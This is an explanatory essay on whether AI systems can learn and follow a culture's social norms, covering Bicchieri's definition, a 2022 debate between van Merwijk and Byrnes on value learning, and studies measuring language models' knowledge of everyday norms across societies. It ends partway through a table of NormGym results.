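# Whether AI systems can learn a culture's norms, and what would make them follow them

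## What a social norm is, and the difference between knowing one and following it

A social norm is a rule of behaviour that members of a group expect one another to follow. They disapprove of or punish anyone who breaks it. Norms govern how close to stand to a stranger, how loudly to talk on a bus and what to wear to a funeral. Few are written into law. People learn them as children or when they move somewhere new, and mostly follow them without thinking. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that write, advise and act for people now encounter the same norms. Such a system may work out what a group considers acceptable and still not act on it, so whether it knows a norm and whether it follows it need separate study.

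Queueing is an example of a social norm. The legal scholar David Fagundes points out in *The Social Norms of Waiting in Line* (2017) that people keep order in queues even among strangers they will probably never meet again, though no law requires it. People can find the norm hard to break even when they have agreed to do so. When the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran an experiment on cutting in line in New York, his researchers often needed half an hour to find the courage, according to Darden's *Waiting in Line Around the World*, an article from the University of Virginia's business school. New Yorkers then reacted angrily nearly half the time. An angry reaction is a sanction, meaning any response that punishes a breach, from a frown to exclusion or a fine. Lost time does not fully explain the anger. In *Queuing Among U2 Fans* (2008), Helweg-Larsen and LoMonaco gave queue-jumping scenarios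 to fans waiting overnight for places near the stage, and the fans were upset even when the intruder slipped in behind them.

Suppose a customer walks straight to the front of a bakery queue in London. She may not know the rule because she comes from a place where people crowd the counter. She may know it and not care. Or she may know it and want to follow it, but have mistaken the queue for a group of friends chatting. A bystander can't tell which from the act alone. It is just as hard to tell why someone follows the rule, since a person who waits her turn may think queue-jumping is unfair or may only be afraid of causing a scene.

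### Bicchieri's definition

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri gave these distinctions a precise form in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of *The Grammar of Society* (2006). Take a rule, a population and a type of situation. The rule is a social norm in that population if a large enough part of it meets two conditions:

- They know that the rule exists and applies to situations of that type.
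- They prefer to conform, provided they believe that enough others conform (an "empirical expectation") and that enough others expect them to conform (a "normative expectation"). Some people also need to believe that those others want them to conform and may reward or punish them.

The population follows the norm if enough of these people think the provisos hold and therefore prefer to conform. A norm can therefore exist where nobody visibly obeys it. Bicchieri's example is the Ik, a starving people whom the anthropologist Colin Turnbull described in 1972. They knew the norm of returning favours but took care to avoid situations where it applied. By Turnbull's account, they mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and create a debt.

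Bicchieri uses a game to show what a conditional preference does. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. A player who cares only about her own payoff will defect whatever the other does, since 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Queues are somewhat similar, because everyone gains from the order but each person would gain a little more by slipping ahead.

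Someone who follows a norm of cooperation ranks the outcomes differently. She likes mutual cooperation best, then mutual defection, then defecting against a cooperator, and least of all cooperating with a defector. So she cooperates if she expects the other player to, and otherwise defects. With a stranger, she has to guess which kind of player she faces, and she revises her guess with experience. Bicchieri thinks this is why cooperation in repeated experiments of this kind starts high and drops steeply once a few players defect. The people who then stop cooperating still know the norm, and they may still rank the outcomes as they did before.

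Bicchieri's definition reconstructs what makes compliance rational, but it doesn't require people to deliberate, and she stresses that most compliance is automatic. She treats beliefs and preferences as dispositions, which show when circumstances change. For example, an honest man may discover that his honesty was conditional only when he finds himself among systematic liars. This reading is useful for studying AI systems because a researcher can test what a system does when nobody seems to be watching, or when everyone else has stopped complying, without first settling whether it wants anything in the way a person does.

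Lawless, in *Social Norms and Social Practices*, uses Bicchieri's account as his example of theories that build norms out of individuals' attitudes and preferences, and argues that attitudes cannot be more basic than norms. *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, counts any social rule about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden as a norm. This looser definition is enough for asking what a system knows. Bicchieri's has the advantage of treating knowing a rule and preferring to follow it as separate conditions, and a person or a machine can meet one without the other.

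### Habits, conventions, moral rules and laws

Her definition also distinguishes norms from habits, such as brushing one's teeth. Nearly everyone does it, but people who learned that their neighbours had stopped would carry on, because their reasons for brushing don't depend on what the neighbours do.

Driving on the right is a convention. Like queueing, it depends on what others do, but a driver who expects everyone else to keep right has no wish to keep left. In her later essay, *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (2014), Bicchieri describes conventions as cases where the interests of the individual and the community align. People typically have to give something up to follow a social norm, which is why social norms carry sanctions.

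People are supposed to follow moral rules, such as the rule against gratuitous harm, whether or not others do. This shows in the excuses they accept. They may consider the excuse that nobody else pays when someone has not paid his dues, but they do not excuse a soldier for murdering prisoners because his whole unit did it. Bicchieri concedes that it is debatable whether the distinction between social norms and moral rules is sharp, and people do abandon moral rules when everyone around them does.

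A law is explicit, comes from the state and carries formal penalties. It can conflict with the social norm, as in a country where bribing officials is illegal but common and tolerated. An AI system that had learned only from the statutes would be badly wrong about what people there expect of one another.

The same behaviour can be a fashion in one group and a social norm in another, depending on what the other members expect and what they do when someone doesn't conform. In one office, dressing down on Fridays is a fashion that anyone may ignore. For a teenager in a Los Angeles gang, the dress code shows loyalty, and the other members punish him for breaking it.

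### What makes a norm belong to a culture

A norm always belongs to the population that holds the expectations behind it, whether that is a motorcycle club or a nation, and the same rule may mean nothing to a neighbouring group. Queueing norms, for example, differ between countries. The Darden article reports that in Japan a seat on a ski lift may travel up empty because nobody assumes that strangers would share it. In the United Arab Emirates, members of the ruling class often walk to the front, and others widely accept it. In Israel, people quote a saying that the shy always lose. These are observations from the researchers' travels, so they illustrate the variety but don't measure it.

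*Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) measures everyday norms with a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies. Participants rated combinations of 15 behaviours and 10 situations, such as singing on a bus or flirting at a funeral, on a six-point scale from extremely inappropriate to extremely appropriate. The order of the 150 combinations was much the same everywhere. People also agreed on what was wrong with each, for example that kissing in a job interview is vulgar and laughing out loud in a library is inconsiderate. Differences between societies were fairly small. Societies that put care and liberty ahead of loyalty, authority and purity were more permissive overall, but stricter about behaviour that bothers other people. Ethiopia and Sweden were at opposite ends of that value scale, and the overall gap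 between their ratings, estimated from the fitted model, was a little under one point on the six-point scale.

That suggests a newcomer, human or machine, arrives already knowing most of what matters. But the survey probably makes learning a culture's norms look easier than it is. It could only cover acts that make sense everywhere, so it missed rules peculiar to one place, and its participants were young (27 on average) and mostly students. It also recorded what participants themselves considered appropriate, whereas Bicchieri holds that a norm depends on what people believe others expect.

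Norms also change over time, so someone who learned a culture's norms from old books would get some of them wrong. Eriksson and colleagues compared their ratings with a survey from twenty years earlier. Crying had become more acceptable in all 22 societies compared, and listening to music on headphones in nearly all of them, while flirting and arguing had become less acceptable in most.

### How a language model is made

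Much of the evidence on machines and norms concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents. A language model is a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values, called parameters. It takes in text and returns a probability for each word or piece of a word that might come next. The system writes by picking one of these words or pieces, adding it to the text and repeating the process.

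Developers build such a model in stages. The first, pretraining, runs the model over an enormous body of text, most of it written by people, including books, news, forum arguments and computer code. At each position, the training procedure compares the model's prediction with the word that came next and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that word more probable. Suppose a man in a story walks straight to the front of a queue, and the next sentence begins with the woman behind him. A model that has learned how queues work will put more probability on "glared" or "coughed" than one that hasn't, and will predict better. Nobody has to label the passage as an example of a norm. The text also includes many people who jump queues, and the model learns to continue their stories too.

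A freshly pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or decline requests. Developers change this in post-training, which usually begins with example conversations showing the replies they want. The model learns to predict those replies. This is a form of imitation learning, which means training a system to act as demonstrators did.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own replies or carries out a long task with tools such as a web browser. A reward function, the rule that assigns scores, grades the result, and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. The scores may come from a second model trained to predict which replies human raters prefer, from an AI grader applying written principles, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Unlike imitation, which moves a model towards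 what people wrote or demonstrated, reinforcement learning can teach conduct that no demonstrator ever showed, as long as it scores well.

### The 2022 exchange

In 2022 two AI safety researchers, Chris van Merwijk and Steven Byrnes, disagreed in an online discussion about which part of the problem is hard. Van Merwijk had written a post about value learning, which he defined as any process by which machines come to both know and care about what people consider good and bad. He called such a process natural to the extent that humans play the same role in it as in raising children.

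He sketched three cases, ranging from unnatural to natural, as illustrations, not proposals. In the first, a superintelligent system scans the internet, models human minds and predicts what humanity would want. In the second, a laboratory hires thousands of people to sit at screens and score one odd example of simulated agents' behaviour after another. In the third, household robots learn from the everyday reactions of the people they live with, for instance not to clear away a plate while someone is still eating from it. Post-training with human raters looks a lot like the second case.

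Van Merwijk worried that unnatural methods lose information. Nobody understands in detail how brains store or acquire values, but people can pass them on fairly well, and a scoring form may not capture what a parent's reaction would have shown. He held this view tentatively and said he had not really argued for it. One commenter objected that upbringing has produced many terrifying humans, so its methods are not a good standard for a far more powerful machine. Van Merwijk replied that human brains still seem to be the only source of information about what is good, however bad some people are.

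Byrnes objected for a different reason, doubting that children take their values mainly from their parents. His own parents regarded downloading music from Napster as theft, but he did it anyway and did not tell them. He meant this to show the influence of other children, but it also shows that someone can know a norm and not follow it. Van Merwijk had suggested that AI systems might differ too much from humans in how they generalise from what they observe. Byrnes thought a difference in reward functions mattered more, since high-functioning psychopaths can understand and imitate the norms they grew up with but do not want to follow them.

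He concluded that learning and following a culture's norms is not too hard for an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, as long as it is motivated to do so. The hard part is giving it that motivation. He argued that there are many ways to learn a culture's norms. People usually learn Bedouin culture by growing up Bedouin, but an adult who moves into a Bedouin community can learn it quite well, and a person can learn some of it by reading about it and watching videos.

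The evidence for this is common experience, and it leaves room for doubt about the last route, reading. Bicchieri observes that people living abroad learn a culture's prohibitions slowly and through blunders. When people obey a prohibition, there is usually nothing to see, and nobody writes down that you shouldn't stare at passers-by. Someone who only reads about a culture also misses the frowns that would correct him if he lived there.

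Van Merwijk answered that Byrnes had assumed away the whole difficulty, since an AGI that already wants to follow human norms can find out the details however it likes. Byrnes thought his point still had substance, because wanting to follow London's norms, whatever they are, is different from wanting to follow a fixed list of rules. Both agreed by then that motivation matters a great deal. Van Merwijk had hoped that the right kind of teaching would make an AGI care about norms as well as know them. Byrnes suspected that genes give people much of this caring before any teaching starts, and that a machine would lack it unless someone built it in.

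Their argument depends on two questions that experiments can address. The first is whether an AI system can learn a particular culture's norms, including the unwritten and unfamiliar ones. The second is what makes a person or a machine follow a norm it already knows. Language models raise a third question that the exchange barely covered, which is whether training by imitation teaches a system to follow norms or only to know them. These models are first trained to imitate what people wrote, and most of those people were following their own group's norms most of the time.

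## What language models know about the norms of different cultures

Researchers can measure what a language model knows about a society's norms by having it predict how people there would rate a behaviour, then comparing the prediction with real ratings. Most earlier benchmarks had models sort behaviour into acceptable and unacceptable, or compared their answers with surveys of broad values such as religiosity, so they couldn't show whether a model can tell a slightly awkward act from a scandalous one.

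### Predicting American judgements

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as crying on a bus or reading in church. Each of 555 people in the United States rated 50 of the scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). In May 2025 the researchers asked GPT-4.5, then one of OpenAI's leading models, to estimate the average American rating of every scenario. The model could use decimals, and the researchers averaged its five answers for each scenario.

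GPT-4.5 missed the true average by 0.68 points on a typical scenario, and all 555 participants missed it by more. In August 2025 the researchers repeated the test with three newer models. Participants could give only whole numbers, so the last column of the table shows the results with the models' answers rounded too.

| Model | Average error, in points | Participants it beat | Participants it beat with rounded answers |
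|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

A few of the errors were large. GPT-4.5 rated waving to a friend in one's own room 3.0, while people rated it 7.7, though the newer models came within about a point. Claude Sonnet 4 rated reading in class almost six points too low, although people consider it perfectly normal. Three of the four models also underrated reading in church. Strimling and colleagues suspect that the participants had hymns and scripture in mind, while the models treated reading during a service as private and rather rude. All four overrated kissing at the movies and underrated mumbling there. When one model rated a scenario too high or too low, the others tended to err in the same direction, so consulting several models would not remove these mistakes.

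The comparison with people is less impressive than it looks, because the models predicted the average rating, whereas the participants said what they themselves found appropriate. Suppose half of all Americans would give kissing at the movies a 2 and the other half a 7. The average is 4.5, so a model that answers 4.5 makes no error, while every participant misses by 2.5 points, even if they all know exactly how opinion divides.

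Strimling and colleagues acknowledge the difference but defend the comparison, arguing that someone who rates appropriateness is mostly reporting a shared standard, not a personal taste. That is plausible for fighting in church but less so for flirting in the park, where people know they disagree. A fair comparison would have both the model and the people predict the average, which they leave to future research. Their result shows that a model trained mainly on text can predict American opinion about hundreds of small unwritten rules with an error of less than one point in ten, but not that Americans know their own norms less well than the model does.

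### From one country to ninety

A model can also predict one country's norms well without knowing anything specific to that country. Someone who knows only that laughing is more appropriate at a party than at a funeral will probably be right in both Ethiopia and Sweden. To show that it knows a particular culture, a model has to predict how that culture's norms differ from others', such as whether Ethiopia or Sweden is stricter about laughing on a bus, and by how much.

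*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) tested this against the 2025 survey of 90 societies by Eriksson and colleagues. The researchers had GPT-5 estimate the average rating of each of the 150 scenarios in each society, on a scale from -2.5 to 2.5. They then preregistered two predictions and repeated the test on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

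They used two measures, and a small example shows the difference between them. Suppose three societies give a behaviour average ratings of -1, 0 and 1. One model estimates -0.5, 0 and 0.5. It puts the societies in the right order, but the differences between them are half the real size. Another model estimates 1, 0 and -1. Its differences are the right size, but it swaps the strictest and most permissive societies.

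A model has to do well on both the size measure and the order measure. The size measure is the standard deviation of the model's estimates across societies divided by the standard deviation of the surveyed averages. It is 0.5 for the model with the right order and 1 for the model with the wrong order. The order measure is the correlation between estimates and surveyed averages across societies, which runs from -1 to 1. It is 1 for the model with the right order and -1 for the other.

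All four models did badly on both. The table gives averages over the 150 scenarios. Its last column repeats the American study's comparison with individual people, averaged over the 90 societies.

| Model | Size of differences (1 = as surveyed) | Correlation across societies | Respondents it beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | .27 | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | .24 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | .23 | 82% |
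| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | .33 | 58% |

GPT-5 had beaten 99% of the Americans. In this study it beat 55% of respondents in the average society and only 5% in the society where it did worst. The scenarios and samples were different, so the results are not strictly comparable, but the drop is very large. Within a single society, the models' estimates still correlated with the survey at .83 to .87 on average. The models could rank behaviours well in almost any society but had much more trouble ranking the societies themselves.

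Small differences might seem the easier fault to repair, since one could simply stretch the model's answers. A little algebra shows why that would not work. Set the surveyed standard deviation to 1, and let *k* be the size of the model's differences and *r* its correlation with the survey. If the model has the overall average right, its mean squared error is

1 + *k*² − 2*kr*

A model that gives every society the same rating has *k* = 0 and an error of 1. GPT-5's average figures, *k* = 0.49 and *r* = .27, give an error of about 0.98, which is only slightly lower. Stretching the differences between societies to full size (*k* = 1) raises the error to 1.46. The error is smallest when *k* equals *r*, so when the correlation is weak, small differences give a lower error than full-sized ones. The calculation is rough because it uses averages over very different scenarios, but it suggests that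 the weak correlation is a more serious problem than the reduced differences.

The correlation was much higher for some behaviours than for others. For GPT-5 it averaged .62 for kissing and .58 for flirting, but .11 for reading a newspaper and .07 for talking. The ranking was similar for the other models. As Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling had predicted, all three later models did better on behaviours that survey respondents were likely to call vulgar. The researchers suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences of this kind. Travel guides, for example, warn visitors about kissing in public, but few mention how people feel about talking in a park. The explanation remains tentative because the survey covered only 15 behaviours.

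The survey could account for some of the shortfall. Its respondents were volunteers, mostly students, and some societies had small samples. Eriksson and colleagues estimate that sampling noise would limit even a perfect predictor to a correlation of about .90, far above what the models reached. Correcting for noise in both the survey and the models' predictions raised the models' correlations only to between .26 and .40. When the researchers asked GPT-5 to predict university students' ratings specifically, its correlation with the students' answers was .30, compared with .28 for the ordinary prompt.

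The models were also more accurate in richer and more developed societies. This may partly reflect a Western bias, but those societies also tended to have more typical norms and to separate acceptable from unacceptable behaviour more sharply, which makes their norms easier to predict. Once the researchers allowed for these differences, most of the link with development disappeared.

### When the prompt names no country

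People who ask a chatbot how to behave at a dinner often do not say where the dinner is. Eriksson and colleagues therefore had the models rate all 150 scenarios without naming a society, and compared the answers with those for each of the 90 societies. In three models, the answers most closely matched those for the United States. In Claude Opus 4.6, Australia was the closest match and the United States was second.

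Each model's default resembled its own picture of American norms, which was somewhat inaccurate. When the default was compared with survey answers from people in each society, the United States ranked only between 4th and 24th closest.

Other researchers have found the same tendency with different methods. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, gave eight models a questionnaire about cultural values. When the prompt specified no culture, most of the models gave answers closest to those of the United States. When it named a country, the answers of seven of the eight moved closer to that country's. The models had trouble matching Japan and China, even though DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had made two of them.

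In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) studied three smaller models whose parameters are public. They built 9,261 scenarios from descriptions of customs in 75 countries. In one, a guest at a birthday party in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present, which the host should put aside to open later. They recorded each model's internal state, the numbers it computes just before it begins to answer, with and without the country's name in the prompt. Adding "United States" changed the state less than adding any other country, as one would expect if the models were already producing American answers. When no country was named, the models' advice fitted the customs of five English-speaking countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) 22 to 26 percentage points more often than those of the other countries. Naming the country cut the gap to between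 7 and 9 points.

Models do not default to an American perspective on every topic. *Metaphors We Compute By* (2026) compared how models write about abstract concepts when a culture is named and when none is. With no culture named, their answers about time were closer to those for American culture than to those for Indian or Brazilian culture, but their answers about success were closer to those for Japanese culture. The evidence for an American default is stronger for everyday conduct and survey questions than for models' writing in general.

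### Missing knowledge or poor elicitation

A model may answer wrongly because it lacks the knowledge or because the prompt failed to bring it out. Eriksson and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data which explanation is right. A better prompt may bring out knowledge the model already has, but missing knowledge has to be added, such as through new training data or learning during use.

Models can have local knowledge that doesn't appear in their answers. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, give the example of pumpkins, which are mostly green in Japan. When asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, GPT-4o answered orange, but it answered green when the question mentioned Japan. They tested seven models on questions about names, cities and customs, and found that the models gave the locally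 correct answer more often when the prompt stated where the user lived than when it was only written in the local language. The gap was usually more than 10 percentage points and tended to be smaller in larger models. Adding a single local word, such as the name of a dish, removed much of the gap.

Naming the country also made the models' stories more alike and more stereotyped. Veselovsky and colleagues avoided this by adding a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal state, which pushed it towards the local culture without any mention of a country. The stories stayed varied and were less stereotyped. So the model already had knowledge of the local culture, and both methods could draw on it.

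This cannot explain the poor results across 90 societies, however, because the main test there named the society in every prompt, which was the remedy that worked best for pumpkins. Changing the wording helped little. The correlations stayed at about .3 or below when the researchers asked directly how appropriate a behaviour was in a society, without mentioning survey respondents.

Eriksson and colleagues also asked the questions in the language of the local survey, for 16 societies and 30 scenarios. Correlations across societies rose by .04 to .12, and every model estimated larger differences between societies, though larger differences were not always more accurate. In Claude Opus 4.6 they doubled, from 41% to 82% of the surveyed size, while its average error hardly changed. The prompt's language may also shift different models in different directions. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does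 It Express?* (2026) found that prompts in the user's native language moved Claude towards collectivist values and Gemini towards individual autonomy.

Algeria and Saudi Arabia were a particularly clean test because people in both countries had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. Translation could not explain differences between their answers, and a model could not use the language of the prompt to tell the countries apart. None of the four models recovered the surveyed differences. On a scale where 1 means full recovery and 0 means none, they scored between -.02 and .10 with English prompts and between -.19 and .06 with Arabic prompts.

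The format of a question can also change the apparent result. In *ScopeBench*, Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether 21 models knew which culture a norm belongs to, using 2,348 norms from 49 countries and 975 that they classed as universal. When Llama 4 Maverick chose from a list of countries that also included "universal", it wrongly chose "universal" for under 2% of the local norms. When it answered yes or no for each country separately, it said yes to at least one wrong country for 33% of those norms.

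Those figures measure different mistakes, so they don't show that the model lost knowledge when the format changed. Some answers counted as wrong may also be right. For example, the Chinese rule against standing chopsticks upright in rice also exists in Japan, but a model that said yes to both countries could lose the point. Still, in the yes-or-no format, all 21 models confused a country with another from its own region more often than with distant ones, even though each question included two distant countries and only one from the region. Models seem to know roughly where a norm comes from but not the details that distinguish neighbouring countries, which fits the result for Algeria and Saudi Arabia.

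Arif and colleagues come closest to separating what models know from what they use in their answers. When told the country, their three models picked the right one of two options 76 to 87% of the time, but gave fully appropriate advice in their own words only 58 to 75% of the time. Much of this gap comes from lucky guesses on the two-option questions, not from knowledge that the models failed to use. A model that knew the answer to 75% of the questions and guessed the rest would get about 87% right with two options, and the best model's scores were almost exactly these.

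They also trained the models further on good answers for 67 of the countries. Fitting advice became more common by 4 to 12 points for those countries and by 4 to 8 points for eight others that the training had left out. The training taught no facts about those eight, so some of the gain probably came from better use of what the models already had. Even so, no model rose above 79%. That ceiling suggests missing knowledge, at least in models of this modest size. (Models may also drop a correct answer when the prompt states a false norm, which is a failure to apply knowledge.)

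The evidence points more to missing knowledge than to bad prompts. The strongest reason is that the same prompt, with the same scale and country names, drew out fairly good knowledge about kissing but almost none about talking. A prompt that hid knowledge in general should have done so for both. A quite different method, such as steering the model's internal state, might still reveal more about ordinary behaviour.

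### Newer models and broader values

Developers have since released successors to all four models in the 90-society test. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash on 40 countries, and the models' results look much better. The test used ten questions from the World Values Survey, on subjects such as religious faith, obedience and national pride. The answers place each country on a map with two axes, one from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival to concern with self-expression.

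On average, the models placed a country 0.15 to 0.24 units from its most recent surveyed position. This is considerably better than placing every country at the centre of the map, which would have been off by an average of 0.40 units. The models also mostly kept countries as far apart as the survey does. Only three of the eight combinations of model and axis showed the compression that affected every model in the test of everyday norms. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) reports similar success within Europe. On one survey outcome, country averages generated by Gemini and Claude correlated with the real ones at .73 and .70 across the 27 EU members.

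These results don't show that newer models have closed the gap, because the newer models were tested on broad values and the older ones on everyday norms. The World Values Survey has run for decades, and a great many books and articles discuss which countries are religious or traditional. Far fewer discuss whether Algerians mind people singing on a bus. Knowing a society's broad values doesn't settle such questions either, since it can be strict about one behaviour and relaxed about another. Only repeating the test on everyday norms would show whether newer models know more about them.

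Even on values, the models were out of date. Daryani and colleagues found that the models' estimates of a country's values best matched a survey taken, on average, between 4.5 and 7 years before the latest one. Adding the year to the prompt barely helped. For ten countries whose values had moved steadily in one direction, the typical model estimate covered between 45 and 68% of that movement. Results for everyday norms were more mixed. When Eriksson and colleagues had their models estimate how ratings had changed over twenty years, the correlation with the measured change ranged from about zero for GPT-5.4 to .46 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

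Ratings of appropriateness also measure only part of what it means to know a norm. In *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026), Rai, Kuang, Bicchieri and colleagues argue that a socially intelligent system must also anticipate who will enforce a rule and how. A visitor may know that people in a town disapprove of eating on the bus but not whether to expect a stare, a scolding from an older passenger or a fine. None of these surveys covers the rules of a particular office or family, which a system would have to learn after being deployed there.

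## Learning an unfamiliar group's norms by watching and taking part

A model trained on text can know only the norms that somebody wrote about. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2019), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, point out that many rules are largely invisible to the people who follow them, who see them as just how things are done. Even where a speed limit is posted, what counts as too fast may depend on the visibility and on whether children are nearby. Norms also differ between groups and change over time, so an AI system will often have to learn a group's rules after joining it.

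Gillian Hadfield, one of the three, uses the term normative competence for the ability to work out from a group's behaviour and sanctions what the group permits, and to act accordingly. In *Alignment is social*, a talk about AI, she claims that a person dropped into any human community, at any point in history, could figure out its norms by observation. A system that had memorised a long list of norms might still be unable to do so.

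### Why researchers test with arbitrary norms

To measure this ability, researchers need norms that a model cannot already know or guess. Many use arbitrary norms, such as dress codes, which a group enforces even though their content does no direct good or harm. A newcomer may guess from a group's needs that it has a rule about sharing food, but not which colour of feather it bans.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call such norms "silly rules", though they stress that people who follow these rules may care deeply about them. They take an example from ethnographers who lived among the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke the whole arrow, including the feathers, over a grill, and keep finished arrows warm. On nine foraging trips in one season, they carried 402 arrows and used nine.

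An AI system could try to learn arrow-making by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from their behaviour. It might conclude that the goal is a straight, hard arrow and leave out the smoking of the feathers. The arrow would fly just as well, but the system would have broken the group's norms. The best evidence that these practices are norms is how the Awá treat the one man who makes his arrows differently, very long and with bright feathers. The others mock him, and he is the only man who does not socialise with the rest of the village.

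Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also used simulations to study why a group would keep rules that do nothing useful. Each simulated group had 100 members, who repeatedly decided whether to stay. Staying was worthwhile only if enough members would punish someone for breaking an important rule, and members had to learn how many would by watching. These arbitrary rules gave them extra chances to learn this without anyone being harmed. The researchers then lowered members' confidence in one another. Groups with many arbitrary rules recovered better, as long as members gave up little by signaling that they were ready to punish. When 90% of interactions concerned such rules, about three quarters of the groups still existed after 250 time steps.

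When the share of punishers had fallen too low, groups with arbitrary rules broke up sooner, which was better for their members. But in groups whose members had good reason to trust one another, arbitrary rules only made members worse off. The simulations show how such rules could help a group, but they don't show that human groups have them for this reason.

### Inferring a norm with Bayes' rule

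A newcomer can learn some norms just by watching. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024) describes a learner that assumes the people around it share a set of norms and mostly obey them while pursuing their own interests. It starts by giving each norm on a list of possible norms a low probability, then raises the probability of those that would explain the behavior it observes.

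Suppose a building has a left door and a right door, and a newcomer thinks there is a 5% chance that the left one is forbidden. If there is no rule, each person is equally likely to use either door. If there is a rule, everyone uses the right one. The newcomer then sees eight people in a row leave by the right door. Under the rule this was certain to happen. Without it, the probability was (1/2)⁸, or 1 in 256. Bayes' rule gives the new probability that the left door is forbidden:

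0.05 × 1 / (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 1/256) ≈ 0.93

The odds start at 1 to 19. Each person who takes the right door doubles them, so after eight people they are 256 to 19.

A sensible learner also allows for people who break rules. If it assumed perfect obedience, one person leaving by the left door would reduce the probability to zero. If it assumes that people obey a norm 95% of the time, the eight observations raise the probability to about 90%. A ninth person leaving by the left door then lowers it to 47%.

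Oldenburg and Tan's learner does this kind of calculation in a simulated world where agents gather apples and have to clean a river to keep the apples growing. It estimates how each agent would act with and without a given norm. An agent that wants apples would normally pick one it passes. If the agent leaves apples alone whenever they grow on someone else's land, a norm against taking them becomes more probable. An observer who knows what people want can notice when they hold back from taking it, even though, as Bicchieri observed, there is usually nothing to see when people obey a prohibition.

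In the main experiment, three experienced agents followed five norms, and the learner chose among 68 candidates that included those five. No agent punished another. After 300 steps, the learner had accepted 83% of the real norms, meaning it gave each of them a probability of at least 95%. Earlier systems that learned norms by trial and error needed millions of steps, though they did not start with such a list of candidates.

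The learner also accepted many false norms, and only 32% of those it accepted were ones the agents were following. Some of the false norms were near-copies of real ones with a different threshold. Others were regularities that it mistook for rules. For example, the agents cleaned the river so regularly that it never became very dirty. The learner therefore never saw anyone move about while the river was more than 55% polluted, and it inferred that moving at such times was forbidden.

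The learner could also miss a real norm because the agents had trouble following it. Farmers had a duty to pay their cleaner in apples, but they had to chase the cleaner to do so and often failed. After 300 steps, the learner gave this norm a probability of only about 40%.

Mistaken beliefs about norms can become correct. When Oldenburg and Tan put three learners together with no established norms, the learners tried out possible norms, watched one another do so, and came to agree on several, many of them arbitrary.

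### Telling a norm from a habit

The door example left out the possibility that people use the right-hand door because the bus stop is on that side, and that nobody would mind if someone used the left. Suppose the newcomer initially considers such a habit four times as likely as a norm. Both explanations predict that people will use the right-hand door, so watching them do it cannot change the ratio between the two. After forty people in a row have used it, chance is no longer a plausible explanation, but the probability of a norm is only 20%, and it would be the same after four thousand people.

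Seeing someone use the left door would help. If that breaks a norm, bystanders might object half the time. If it only departs from a habit, they might object one time in fifty, for some unrelated reason. An objection is then 25 times as likely under the norm, so it raises the probability of a norm from 20% to about 86%. If nobody objects, the probability falls to about 11%. The figures are invented, but they show that a sanction can settle whether a pattern is a norm or only a habit, which regular behaviour alone leaves open, and that the absence of a sanction is also evidence.

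Hadfield similarly says that many models of normative behaviour concentrate on compliance, when the best way to understand a normative system is to look at what people punish, because punishment sustains the norms. Oldenburg and Tan's learner had no sanctions to observe, which helps explain why it mistook regularities for rules.

But real sanctions are often hard to interpret. Wynn, Satija and colleagues note in *Reading the Room* (2026) that people often punish a breach with silence, avoidance or exclusion, and that online communities remove posts without explaining why. Someone treated this way may realise she did something wrong without knowing what.

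### NormGym

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) describes a test in which a newcomer can learn from both the behaviour of others and sanctions. The test is set in simulated public places, such as a café or a library, laid out as a grid. An AI model controls the newcomer, and simple programs control the five to nine other agents there at any time. Almost all of these agents follow the local norm. The newcomer has an errand with two goals, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. It earns 10 points for each goal and loses 20 each time it breaks the norm. Whenever any agent breaks the norm, a red cross appears beside it for one step.

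The test has 50 arbitrary norms, and each community has one of them. The newcomer knows that it has to work out a norm, but not which one. It spends 200 steps in the café, writing down its best guess at every step. One of the other agents ignores the norm, so the newcomer can observe violations. The newcomer then runs new errands using its final guess, three in the café and three in another place. Li and colleagues arranged the errands so that the shortest route always breaks the norm. A run counts as a joint success only if the newcomer reaches both goals without violating the norm.

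The table shows joint success in the café, in percent.

| Kind of norm | Example | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Nobody may leave by the left door | 69.4 | 69.4 | 36.1 | 100 | 100 |
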